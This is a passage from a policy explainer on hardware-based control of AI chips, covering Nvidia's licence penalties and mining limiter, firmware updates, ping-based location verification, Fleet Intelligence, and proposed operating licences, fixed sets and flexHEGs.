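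Suppose the newspaper's neocloud uses this software and loses contact with Nvidia's licence server at noon on a Monday. The newspaper's AI would run normally until noon the following Monday, then slow almost to a halt. If the neocloud restarted the virtual machine on Wednesday, the machine would have no licence, so the 20-minute limit would presumably apply instead.

Nvidia's graphics products have had a more gradual penalty for running without a licence. In version 16, the software limits the frame rate to 15 a second and slows CUDA programs after 20 minutes without a licence, according to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*. After 24 hours the limit falls to 3 frames a second and CUDA stops working. These rules also cover some whole GPUs, such as those in workstations for professional 3D graphics. For ordinary PC applications on a whole GPU, Nvidia relies on the contract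 alone, and its status tool shows the product as licensed whether or not the customer has paid.

Nvidia's licence for its virtual GPU software is the closest existing equivalent to an operating licence, meaning a signed permission that expires and without which a chip would stop or slow down. Nvidia has solved some of the problems an operating licence would raise, including what to do when a network fails and how to restore service quickly. However, customers agree to these terms when they buy the software, and Nvidia publishes the penalties in advance. The hospital runs its model on whole chips without the virtual GPU software, so it doesn't need this licence.

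### The 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining

In 2021 Nvidia used drivers to restrict what buyers could do with its chips. Cryptocurrency miners were buying gaming GPUs to earn Ethereum, a digital currency that then paid people for doing enormous numbers of repetitive calculations. Nvidia announced that drivers for its new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). It also introduced a separate line of processors for miners, so it had a commercial interest in selling to gamers and miners separately.

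Nvidia claimed that its limit on Ethereum mining with the GeForce RTX 3060 would be hard to remove. A "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and its firmware would protect the limit, and installing an older driver would not restore full mining speed, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*. Within weeks, Nvidia itself undid the limit by sending driver 470.05, which lacked the complete limiting code, to developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing programme. Two technology websites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, confirmed that the card then mined at full speed, as AnandTech reported in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. Nvidia said it had included internal development code by mistake and withdrew the driver, but mining communities would already have copies, according to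 TechSpot's *Nvidia removes driver that bypassed the RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limiter*.

Nvidia later added the limit to three more models, but only to newly made cards with a label on the box. In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling wrote that the limit did not apply "to cards already purchased".

RTX 3060 owners could not have avoided the limit by refusing updates, because the card launched with it and no earlier driver existed. For the other three models, Nvidia chose not to limit cards it had already sold. The episode is therefore a precedent for selling restricted chips, but not for restricting chips after sale.

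Ethereum mining was also easy to detect, because every miner ran the same public algorithm. AI programs vary much more and use arithmetic that is common in scientific computing, so a driver that tried to slow only AI would probably miss some AI programs and slow some other software by mistake. On a data-centre accelerator, a maker could avoid this problem by slowing every program.

The accidental release also shows how fragile such a restriction can be. If Nvidia publishes a working driver without the limit, owners can copy it and keep using it. Nvidia might stop future chips from accepting that driver, but it cannot delete the copies.

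### Signing an update and installing it

Nvidia's signing key lets it create firmware that its chips will accept, but someone who controls the hospital's server still has to install it. The main firmware comes with the driver, which loads it from the server's disk when the GPU starts, not from Nvidia over the internet. If the hospital's staff leave the firmware files alone, the hospital keeps the version it has. A government that ordered Nvidia to sign a harmful update would also need someone who controls the server to install it.

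Nvidia and others can get around the obstacle in several ways, though. A hospital that needs a new driver for a security fix normally gets new main firmware in the same package. The newspaper has no say because its neocloud decides whether to install updates. New chips arrive with whatever Nvidia has put in them, and at recent growth rates these chips would make up most of the world's AI computing power within about a year.

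Another route to a GPU's firmware is the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer in most data-centre servers that lets technicians restart, inspect and update the machine remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how a technician who logs in to it can update the GPU's firmware, and warn that the effects could be catastrophic if the wrong person got access. The signature check would stop an intruder from installing homemade firmware, but not necessarily from installing a different official version. Controlling driver updates therefore doesn't fully protect a machine whose controller is open to the internet.

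Flaws in the firmware are a further risk. An attacker who found a mistake in the code that checks signatures might be able to run firmware that Nvidia never approved, so even owners who worry about Nvidia's power over their chips have good reason to want its security fixes.

### Refusing updates

The simplest defence is to keep a driver and firmware version that works and install nothing newer. This prevents Nvidia from adding functions to the hospital's existing chips, but does nothing about functions already there.

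Missed security fixes become more dangerous over time, because attackers can study a published fix to learn about the flaw it repairs. The danger also depends on who can use the machines. A hospital where a few trusted employees run one model is safer with old software than a neocloud where strangers run their own programs on the same hardware.

Old drivers also limit which new models the hospital can run. Nvidia releases versions of CUDA and the driver together, such as CUDA 13.0 with driver 580.65.06 (Nvidia, 2025). If a new model needed a newer CUDA, the hospital might have to update its driver or pay engineers to adapt the model. Adding chips from a later generation would also require a driver that supports them.

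The hospital may not be able to undo an update after accepting it. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software rollback, in which an attacker reinstalls an old version with known flaws, among the threats that confidential computing addresses. Protection against rollback improves security, but it could also prevent an owner from returning to a version they trusted more. It makes sense to decide whether the machine needs an update before installing it.

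### Working offline

The ministry could disconnect its data centre from outside networks. Nobody could then send commands to its chips remotely, and Nvidia's services could not collect information about them. Staff would test updates elsewhere and carry them in by hand. The ministry could keep using attestation and licensing, because Nvidia provides local programs for both, but it would no longer learn immediately when Nvidia revoked a certificate. It might therefore continue to trust a chip or driver that Nvidia already knew was unsafe.

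Disconnecting also makes AI much less useful. The ministry could still use AI to summarise its own files, but not to search the web, answer questions from the public or work with systems in other ministries. The newspaper cannot disconnect at all, because it reaches its rented machines through the internet.

Isolation would not stop a function that switched itself on at a certain date. If future chips needed regular permission to keep running, disconnecting them could cause the failure that the ministry wanted to avoid.

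### Commissioning an audit

An audit could check for hidden functions before the ministry relied on a chip. The ministry's engineers can read the source code of the open kernel modules, build it and install their own copy. The firmware is closed, so auditors would need Nvidia's cooperation or would have to work backwards from the machine code. A large cloud company or a government is more likely than a hospital to persuade Nvidia to share its source code with them. Even then, the auditors would have to confirm that the code they read produces the firmware Nvidia distributes. Attestation could then show that each chip runs the version they examined.

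Testing alone cannot rule out a hidden function. Suppose a chip would shut down on receiving one secret 128-bit code. About 3.4 × 10³⁸ codes are possible, so a tester who tried a billion every second for a hundred years would have roughly one chance in 10²⁰ of finding the right one.

The hardware is harder to examine than the firmware. In principle, auditors could scan a finished chip and compare its circuits with the design, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an open research problem. The paper also treats untrusted suppliers as a severe difficulty for security features built into chips. It proposes that researchers develop thoroughly checked, open-source designs for those features and that makers adopt them in leading chips. A small team can't produce that kind of assurance for chips already in its data centre.

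An audit also covers only the version the auditors examined. If Nvidia releases new firmware the next month, the ministry must pay for another review, accept the update unchecked or go without the latest fixes. Owners could share the cost, since a hospital in one country and a bank in another may run the same files.

They could also agree to stagger their updates. If half the accelerators in a country stay three months behind the latest release, a fault that appears within those three months affects only the other half. This would help with accidents, such as a faulty driver that crashes machines, but a maker that wanted to do harm could have the function wait six months, until nearly everyone had installed it.

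## How does location verification work, and what does it reveal?

Chip makers often don't know where their chips end up. In an interview for Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale gives smugglers an opportunity.

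The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls at the Commerce Department, uses trade data, intelligence, tips from companies and overseas inspections to look for smuggling. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where chips go after the first export. The article, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia within six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. On paper, that company could have looked much like the hospital in the earlier example.

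Location verification means any method of checking that a chip is at the location listed in its export approval. The method that has attracted the most interest uses the speed of light.

### Timing a signed reply

Ping-based location verification times a chip's signed reply to a trusted server, which sets an upper limit on the distance between them. Suppose the newspaper's neocloud has permission to run its chips in Kuala Lumpur, and a trusted server is in the same city.

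1. The server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its own secret key and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives.
4. The server checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip, then converts the delay into a maximum distance.

The random number and the signature do the same jobs as in attestation, which recent Nvidia chips already support, so supporters think the method needs no new hardware. The maximum distance comes from one line of arithmetic:

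distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels to the chip and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds (ms), the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.005 / 2 = 500 km from the server. A round trip between Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen, which are roughly 2,500 km apart, would take about 25 ms even over a perfectly straight fibre, so the chip is not in Shenzhen.

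A cautious regulator would repeat the calculation with the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, because some links, such as radio, are faster than fibre. This raises the limit to 750 km, which holds whatever route the message took because no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum.

| Round-trip time | Maximum distance, fibre | Maximum distance, vacuum | Is Shenzhen ruled out? |
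| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Yes |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only on the fibre figure |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | No |

The round-trip time also includes the time the chip spends computing its signature, which makes the chip look farther away than it is.

A 500 km limit around Kuala Lumpur excludes China, but the circle also contains Singapore and part of Sumatra. More servers can narrow the area, because the chip must be inside every server's circle. If a second server in Bangkok got a reply within 12 ms, the chip would be within 1,200 km of Bangkok, assuming the signal travelled at the speed of light in fibre. That would exclude Singapore, which is about 1,400 km away. Using the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 1,800 km, and Singapore would be possible again.

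### How close the servers have to be

Internet traffic rarely travels in a straight line or at full speed, so a server usually has to be much closer to the chip than the formula suggests. An online essay, *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, gives an example with a time limit of 6 ms. In theory, a chip 600 km away could answer over fibre within that limit. The essay assumes a more realistic delay of 0.03 ms per kilometre, six times the minimum, so the server must be within 100 km. Building a network of trusted servers that close to every sensitive chip would be difficult but possible, according to the essay.

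Verifying a chip's location more precisely requires a faster exchange. The CAIS Action Fund, an American group that campaigns for the Chip Security Act, defends verifying that a chip stays within a 50-mile (80 km) radius. The whole exchange would then have to finish within 0.8 ms at the speed of light in fibre, or about 0.5 ms at its speed in a vacuum. An exchange with a server in the same city might be that fast if the chip could sign quickly enough, but a chip that took 2 ms to sign would fail even if it were in the next room.

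Location is also hard to verify near borders. To prove that a data centre 150 km from a country under export controls is outside that country, a server next to it must receive a reply within 1 ms, again assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Ping checks are therefore much better at distinguishing Malaysia from China than at distinguishing two neighbouring countries.

### Why a slow or missing reply proves nothing

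A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply has many innocent explanations, such as a congested network, an indirect cable route or a busy machine. A chip may also not answer because it has broken, its owner has switched it off, or a firewall blocks the message. A ministry that disconnected its data centre from outside networks would fail every check, even if its chips had never moved.

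Repeating the check deals with some of these problems. The server can send a hundred challenges and keep only the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough to rule out a distant location. If no reply is fast, the owner's explanation for the delay needs investigating.

Some invented numbers show how much investigation might be needed. Suppose 100,000 chips are due for a check, and 1,000 of them have been smuggled and don't respond. If 3% of the other 99,000 also fail to respond, that adds 2,970 silent chips, and only about a quarter of the total are smuggled. If operators repair or reconnect most of their machines within a month, so that just 0.5% of the legitimate chips are still silent, the smuggled share rises to about two-thirds, but BIS would still need to send someone to look.

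Slow replies can still be useful clues. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that added delay can only widen the area where the chip could be, so an oddly large area would itself look suspicious. AI Frontiers agrees, and adds that an imperfect check could give BIS earlier leads and raise the risk for smugglers. This is a sensible case for using ping checks to choose which data centres to inspect, but not for punishing owners automatically, because a bad network connection can produce the same result as a smuggled chip.

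### Satellites, declarations and inspections

Satellite positioning signals are too weak to pass through the walls of a data centre, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, and they are easy to fake. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared satellite positioning with timing in *Location Verification for AI Chips* and preferred timing, which is much less precise but harder to falsify and still precise enough for export controls. Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering, in *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, that locating a chip by nearby Wi-Fi or Bluetooth transmitters would require somebody to map them all and keep the map up to date.

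A different idea is to check whether machines have stayed together. Mark Tehranipoor, an engineering professor at the University of Florida, described to Semiconductor Engineering a system in which neighbouring machines keep contacting one another and detect if one leaves. This is less intrusive because it doesn't reveal where the group is. It would detect someone taking a few servers out of a Saudi data centre, but not someone moving the whole group.

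The cheapest method is to ask the owner where the chips are. The declaration creates a record, and the owner may be prosecuted if it is false, but a dishonest owner can submit the same form as an honest one. Burga calls the present arrangement "kind of an honor-based system". Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American authorities have hidden tracking devices in chip shipments that look risky. These devices can expose a smuggling route, but they reveal little about a chip once someone has unpacked it.

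Inspectors who visit the data centre can compare serial numbers with the sales record and see whether the machines are running. Inspections don't require the chips to be online, so they suit the ministry's disconnected data centre. However, visits are expensive and infrequent. If an inspector comes once a year, a chip removed the day after a visit can be gone for almost twelve months before anyone notices, whereas a ping check can run every day.

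*Tracking AI Chips*, a CSET report by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, gives the most thorough comparison of location verification methods. It covers five kinds: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes satellites, network maps and pings. The report judges each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping checks meet all four criteria. The rest fall short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

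CSET then compared the costs of the two methods that passed, ping checks and physical inspections. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would find and at what cost. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks in any scenario. These results come from a model, though, and nobody knows the true amount of smuggling. Feldgoise compares it to an iceberg whose hidden part might be 50% or 90%. He also says that ping checks have serious limitations. CSET concludes in its summary of the study that the best system would probably combine ping checks with a small number of physical inspections.

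### The H100 demonstration and the price of a network

Transformer reports a successful demonstration of ping-based verification on Nvidia's H100 chips. Google Cloud Run, a service that rents out computing capacity on demand, supplied the trusted servers. The demonstration shows that a data-centre chip can sign its replies and that ordinary cloud servers can time them. It is weaker evidence of how the method would perform across thousands of data centres with poor connections and uncooperative owners.

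IAPS estimates that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reports a much larger IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The two estimates are probably for different networks, and renting cloud servers, as was done in the H100 demonstration, could account for much of the gap.

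A *Financial Times* investigation, which Transformer cites, found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips secretly reached China in three months. Even the most expensive network would cost about 1% of that amount each year. The cost estimates for the network leave out the investigators who would have to follow up the alarms, and who may cost more than the network itself.

According to AI Frontiers, chips already in use have the necessary hardware but would need new firmware before they could answer the servers. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that a rollout could take as little as six months. That may be optimistic for existing chips, because a smuggler has no reason to install the update, but new chips could ship with it.

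### Spoofing, scale and cybersecurity

The check's security depends on the chip's key staying secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access might be able to extract the key. They propose instead to recognise each GPU by small physical differences between chips, and their prototype re-identified up to 100% of the chips in small tests. It is unknown whether this would work on hundreds of thousands of chips after years of heat and wear.

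Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that a chip that measures its distance from outside servers must also be able to confirm that the servers are genuine, and he described designs that do this. The known weaknesses therefore have plausible remedies, but nobody has published a test in which a well-funded attacker tries to defeat the complete system. The method will probably work better against careless smugglers than against a state.

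Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage and a risk* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers in opaque facilities, and useful results would require vast infrastructure and reliable cooperation between countries. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, made a similar complaint in March 2026, calling the proposed mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

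Nvidia's own engineers seem more confident. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview and notes that the company put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the answer, but Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) supports him, reporting that Nvidia had built such a feature and demonstrated it privately. Ping checks also need only an occasional fast reply, not real-time tracking, so the claim that the method can't work at scale now looks weak.

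The other half of Tech Policy Press's argument, that a chip's location doesn't reveal who uses it or for what, is harder to answer. A GPU in Singapore might run cloud services for an American company or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases. Daily ping checks could confirm that the neocloud's chips remain in Kuala Lumpur without revealing who rents them.

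The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, by Mark Dalton, argues that the Chip Security Act would create an "attack surface", meaning new places for hackers to break in. Burga replies that verification adds hardly any and that the dangerous idea is geofencing, which would restrict or disable a chip outside an approved area. Anyone who gained control of a geofencing system could shut chips down. Burga is right that reporting a location is much less dangerous than acting on it, and a chip that can already attest over a network gains little exposure from answering a timed challenge. He may underrate the risk from the records the checks would create. A database of where thousands of accelerators are, and who bought them, would attract spies even if it gave them no access to the chips.

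Supporters have a partial answer to concerns about what location verification reveals. The Heritage Foundation says a timing check can confirm a location without sending any other data. The CAIS Action Fund says companies would hold the results and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, with no live feed to government agencies.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

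While Congress debated compulsory checks, Nvidia introduced a voluntary monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. It is free to anyone who owns or operates Nvidia's data-centre GPUs or rents them in the cloud. The user installs a small program, or agent, on each server. The agent collects data and sends it to Nvidia's cloud, where the user can view their machines on a dashboard.

Besides location, the service collects data on how busy each GPU is, how much power it uses, how hot it runs, what errors it has had and the condition of its connections to other chips. It also compares driver and firmware versions across the customer's machines and checks the integrity of each GPU once a day through attestation. These checks work on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on older Hopper chips such as the H100, which can still join the service. Nvidia also plans to collect anonymous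 data about faults across its customers' machines to predict failures.

The neocloud can use this information to catch an overheating GPU before it fails. It would also show Nvidia how heavily its customers are using their GPUs. The CAIS Action Fund notes that power readings could reveal when a company is training AI. A ping check would show only that a chip was switched on and within a certain distance.

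Nvidia says the service cannot disable chips because its agent is read-only and doesn't change the server's configuration. A program that only reads and reports has no command for stopping a chip. The agent's source code is public, so the hospital's engineers could check this, and they could save a sample of its output to see what data would leave the building. These checks are better evidence than a promise, but they cover only the agent. The main firmware on the GPU is still closed, and a new version of the agent would need a new check.

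It is less clear how Fleet Intelligence establishes a chip's location. In December 2025 an Nvidia official described an optional software update, starting with Blackwell chips, that would estimate location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia did not mention measuring delays when it announced the finished service. It described machines grouped by the physical or cloud location where the customer enrolled them. If enrollment is the only source of location data, the service verifies a chip's identity but relies on the customer to report its location accurately.

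Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA will Einsatzorte und Cloud-Zugriffe stärker kontrollieren* reports that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by November 2026. That is about 1% of the roughly 10 million accelerators Nvidia had shipped by the end of 2025. The share should grow, since Nvidia is making the tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. Nvidia also plans to keep visiting sites after delivery to confirm that chips are still there, so it evidently doesn't think software is enough.

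### What a list of chips is worth

Location checks need a record of which chip belongs where. IAPS suggests pairing them with a central chip registry, which would show regulators who holds each chip and whether it has been found in a prohibited location. The registry could not stop or slow a chip, so listing the hospital in it would not change how the hospital's model reads scans.

The list would also make it easier to aim other kinds of pressure at a single customer. A government that objected to the ministry's AI could tell Nvidia to refuse the ministry's next order or stop supporting its machines, without affecting the hospital. Otherwise, it might have to block sales to the whole country, which would anger Nvidia's other customers there and reduce Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia can already revoke the certificate of an individual GPU, and it could use the list to choose which ones. Because pressure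 on one customer does less harm to Nvidia and its other customers, a government may be more willing to use it.

Officials could also make cooperation a condition of supply. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* proposes tighter restrictions on chips that are easy to smuggle or misuse, with an exemption for those that include security features. Buyers who refused the features would face the stricter rules.

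Many buyers would still be better off. IAPS argues that location checks could reduce the need for export bans and licences that cover entire countries, and Burga expects that the United States could ship more chips to countries it only partly trusts. The hospital might get accelerators next year that it cannot get today, but its supplier would know more about it. Whether the hospital became more or less independent would depend on its government's relations with the United States.

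The list would reveal less about people who rent chips. The newspaper would not appear on it because it rents from a neocloud, though the neocloud knows its tenants and could be made to name them. Smuggled chips would appear only under the name of their first buyer. Most of the pressure would therefore fall on owners who had bought their chips legally and answered every check.

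## How would remote disabling or operating licences work?

Even with a complete list of who owns which chips, a government that wanted to stop the hospital's AI could only restrict its future supplies and support. An operating licence would apply to the chips the hospital already has. Unlike an ordinary chip, a licensed chip would run only while its permission was current, so the issuer could stop it by not renewing the permission.

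An operating licence is one example of a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function that uses a chip's own features to check or enforce a rule about its use. Nobody has shown that any data-centre accelerator on sale contains one, but chip companies already sell similar licences. Nvidia licenses its virtual GPU software, and Intel On Demand customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a processor. But the people who propose licences for AI chips mostly want to enforce export controls, or to let rival countries check that each is keeping to a future treaty on AI.

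### Offline licensing

In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a scheme with three parts: a licence, a meter that counts how much work the chip does, and a throttle that slows or stops it. O'Gara and colleagues describe how the parts could fit together.

1. The issuer writes a small file containing the chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence and the amount of work it allows.
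2. The issuer signs the file with a secret key.
3. The chip checks the signature against the issuer's public key, which the maker has stored in memory that nobody can change.
4. The chip confirms that the identity number is its own and that it has not already used that licence.
5. The meter counts the chip's work until the allowance runs out.
6. The chip then stops or slows down until its owner loads another licence.

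The signature check resembles the one that firmware must pass at start-up. In this scheme, called offline licensing, the chip can do all this without an internet connection. Staff at the ministry's disconnected data centre could fetch licences elsewhere and carry them in.

How long a licence lasts for an owner depends partly on what it counts. If it allows 30 days of arithmetic at full speed, a neocloud that runs its chips around the clock would use it up in 30 days, while a hospital that runs them six hours a day would take 120. The meter could also count elapsed time, energy, data moved to memory or clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. If it counted only one kind of arithmetic, owners might switch to another, so O'Gara and colleagues see some benefit in tracking several quantities at once.

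The throttle could be mild. If the hospital's chips ran at a tenth of their normal speed, a scan that took 20 seconds to read would take more than three minutes. A radiology department could probably tolerate that delay, but it would be too long for a newspaper that needs answers while readers wait.

Offline licensing may not need new hardware. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a minimal version in which a regulator issues the licences and the chip maker adds the licence check through a firmware update. It estimates that existing chips could support this within a year if they have certain fairly common security features. The owner would still have to install the update, and could avoid the check by going back to older firmware unless the chip blocked the downgrade.

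In *Secure, Governable Chips*, CNAS (2024) proposed linking an operating licence to the terms of an export approval. The Commerce Department sets those terms, so the department or a company acting for it would be the natural issuer. Early versions could be firmware on chips bound for places with a high risk of smuggling, and later versions could have stronger protection. The strength needed depends on whether the chips' owner would make little effort to attack the mechanism, would spend heavily on an attack but fear discovery, or wouldn't care about being discovered. A firmware licence might be enough for a hospital, but probably not for a neocloud with a secret client in China, and still less for a government that had seized a data centre.

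Chip makers might adopt operating licences to avoid export restrictions. In December 2024 CNAS recommended that new restrictions exempt chips with approved security and governance features. If an operating licence were one of those features, customers in affected countries might be able to buy only chips that require one.

### The fixed set

RAND's other 2024 proposal, the fixed set, would limit how many chips can work together without slowing the individual chips. Training a very large model takes thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange results. If a chip can communicate quickly only with a fixed group of others, that group can't become part of a much larger machine.

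Each chip would check the identity of the chips it is connected to. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the traffic between chips and giving the decryption keys only to an approved group, so that other chips would receive only scrambled data. Nvidia's H100 already has circuits that encrypt its connection to the server, but the faster links between GPUs would probably need them too. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that minor modifications to existing technology would probably be enough for a similar limit if inspectors had access to the site.

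Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. This would block training but not everyday use. To take invented numbers, suppose the outside link carries 10 megabytes per second and the group writes 100,000 tokens (word fragments) per second at 4 bytes each. The answers take up 0.4 megabytes per second, or 4% of the link. To train a model with 400 billion parameters together with other groups, the chips would have to send out their proposed changes to all the parameters, about 800 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. One exchange would take about 22 hours, and a training run may need many thousands of exchanges.

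However, researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. Compressing the same exchange a hundredfold would cut it to 13 minutes. An owner could also get around the limit by breaking the protection on a few chips and using them as a bridge between groups, or by sending data on a slower route through the server's main processor.

For diffused AI, a group that the maker fixes before delivery has a great advantage over a licence because nobody can use it later to turn off the hospital's chips. It would hinder the ministry if it wanted to train its own large model. Somebody also has to approve replacements for broken chips. If 5% of a 128-chip group failed each year, the ministry would need about six approvals a year. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss a version with an adjustable cap, which an authority could change after delivery. Replacement approvals and an adjustable cap would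 both bring back some of the dependence on a distant issuer.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A third design replaces the single built-in rule with a processor that can enforce many. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding such "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs, to AI accelerators. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a study for the British government research funding agency ARIA, examined their use in international security. A "guarantee processor" would make claims about the chip's past and future behaviour that outsiders could check. For example, it might certify that the chip took no part in any training run above an agreed size last month and will be blocked from joining one next month.

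According to Scher and Thiergart, a processor could save snapshots of a chip's memory or control which other chips that chip connects to. An inspector could compare the snapshots with what the owner had declared. The same processor could require an operating licence, which *flex HEGs memo* (2024) lists as a possible rule.

The memo sets two conditions for the design. Any practical way around the check, including highly sophisticated physical tampering, must leave the chip permanently unusable. The people in charge must also be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. Governments would then not have to predict today which rules they will want in 2035, but whoever can sign a new rule would have far more power than the issuer of a simple licence. For example, a government could begin with a limit on enormous training runs, and its successor could use the same chips to forbid a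 particular model or customer.

Estimates of how much new hardware flexHEGs would need vary with the version. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues treat flexHEGs as external devices that intercept data passing between chips. They also think some could be added to existing machines, but expect the strongest to need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

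### How close are these designs to working?

Software can enforce a licence against an owner who follows the rules. Enforcement is harder against an owner who can work on the chip in a laboratory for months. Ordinary security features protect the owner from outsiders, but here the owner is the potential attacker.

Most research on tamper-proof electronics concerns small, low-power devices such as smart cards. An AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts, so a sealed enclosure around it has to release a lot of heat while keeping probes out, and it has to let technicians replace broken parts. O'Gara and colleagues add that some tools for attacking chips, such as scanning electron microscopes, are getting cheaper. They list responses to a break-in ranging from erasing the key required for startup to setting off a thin layer of explosive-like material on the chip's surface.

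False alarms are expensive if each one destroys a chip. Suppose each enclosure raised one false alarm in a thousand years of use. A data centre with 10,000 enclosures would have about ten false alarms a year. If each chip were worth $40,000, the data centre would lose about $400,000 of hardware a year, and a training run that used every chip could stop about once every five weeks.

Researchers who have assessed these mechanisms are mostly sympathetic to the idea, which makes their caution more convincing. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they studied, which cover much more than licences, needed years of research before they would be ready. In 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that security features built into chips still posed "unsolved technical problems" and that insecure chips might have to be replaced. They expected that states could probably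 get around both built-in and external devices until there was substantial progress. Newer designs would put thousands of small security blocks on each chip, each checking for permission separately, so that an attacker couldn't unlock the chip by defeating just one. These designs would need new silicon, so they couldn't help with chips already delivered.

Other estimates for the more demanding mechanisms are 18 months to four years of research, then about four more years before enough chips have them. The four-year rollout looks too long if computing power is what matters, because at recent growth rates, chips made after a given date would provide most of the world's AI computing power within one year and about 98% within four.

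The obstacles protect chip owners less than they might seem to. A design that can't stop a determined state may still stop a hospital, which lacks the equipment to tamper with chips and doesn't want to break the law. An imperfect licence could therefore fail against the smugglers it was meant for and still give its issuer power over other chip owners.

### What happens when renewal stops

Suppose 100,000 chips hold 30-day licences that expire evenly over the month, and one day the issuer stops renewing them. About 3,300 chips shut off each day. Half are off by day 15, and the last shut off on day 30. In general, if *N* chips hold *L*-day licences that expire evenly, *N* × *t* / *L* chips are off after *t* days, for *t* up to *L*.

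| Licence length | Chips lapsing each day | Half are off by | Longest a stolen chip keeps running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 days | 14,300 | Day 4 | 7 days |
| 30 days | 3,300 | Day 15 | 30 days |
| 90 days | 1,100 | Day 45 | 90 days |
| 365 days | 270 | Day 183 | 365 days |

The last two columns show the basic trade-off. A short licence soon makes a stolen chip useless, but it gives honest owners just as little time to react to a hostile issuer. A reserve of future licences would give honest owners more time, but it would also help a thief who stole it along with the chips.

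The decline is smooth only across a large number of chips. The hospital might have eight chips and load all their licences on the same morning. If renewal stopped when those licences had nine days left, the hospital would notice nothing for nine days and then lose all eight chips at once.

Refusing to renew licences takes effect much faster than a ban on sales, which leaves existing chips working. A country whose chips all needed 30-day licences could have none running a month after renewals stopped. A month is too little time to order replacements from another supplier, let alone install them and adapt the software.

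Because each licence names a specific chip, the issuer can choose whose chips keep working. It could renew the licences for a hospital's chips, for example, and refuse to renew those of a neocloud that a newspaper relies on. A licence valid on any chip would prevent this, but it would also unlock every smuggled chip, which would defeat the purpose of export control.

### Sharing the signature

Several parties could share the power to issue licences. In a *k*-of-*n* scheme, *n* parties each have a key, and the chip accepts a licence with valid signatures from any *k* of them. Blocking a licence takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals, which leave only *k* − 1 willing signers. With three parties, that means one refusal under 3-of-3, two under 2-of-3 and three under 1-of-3.

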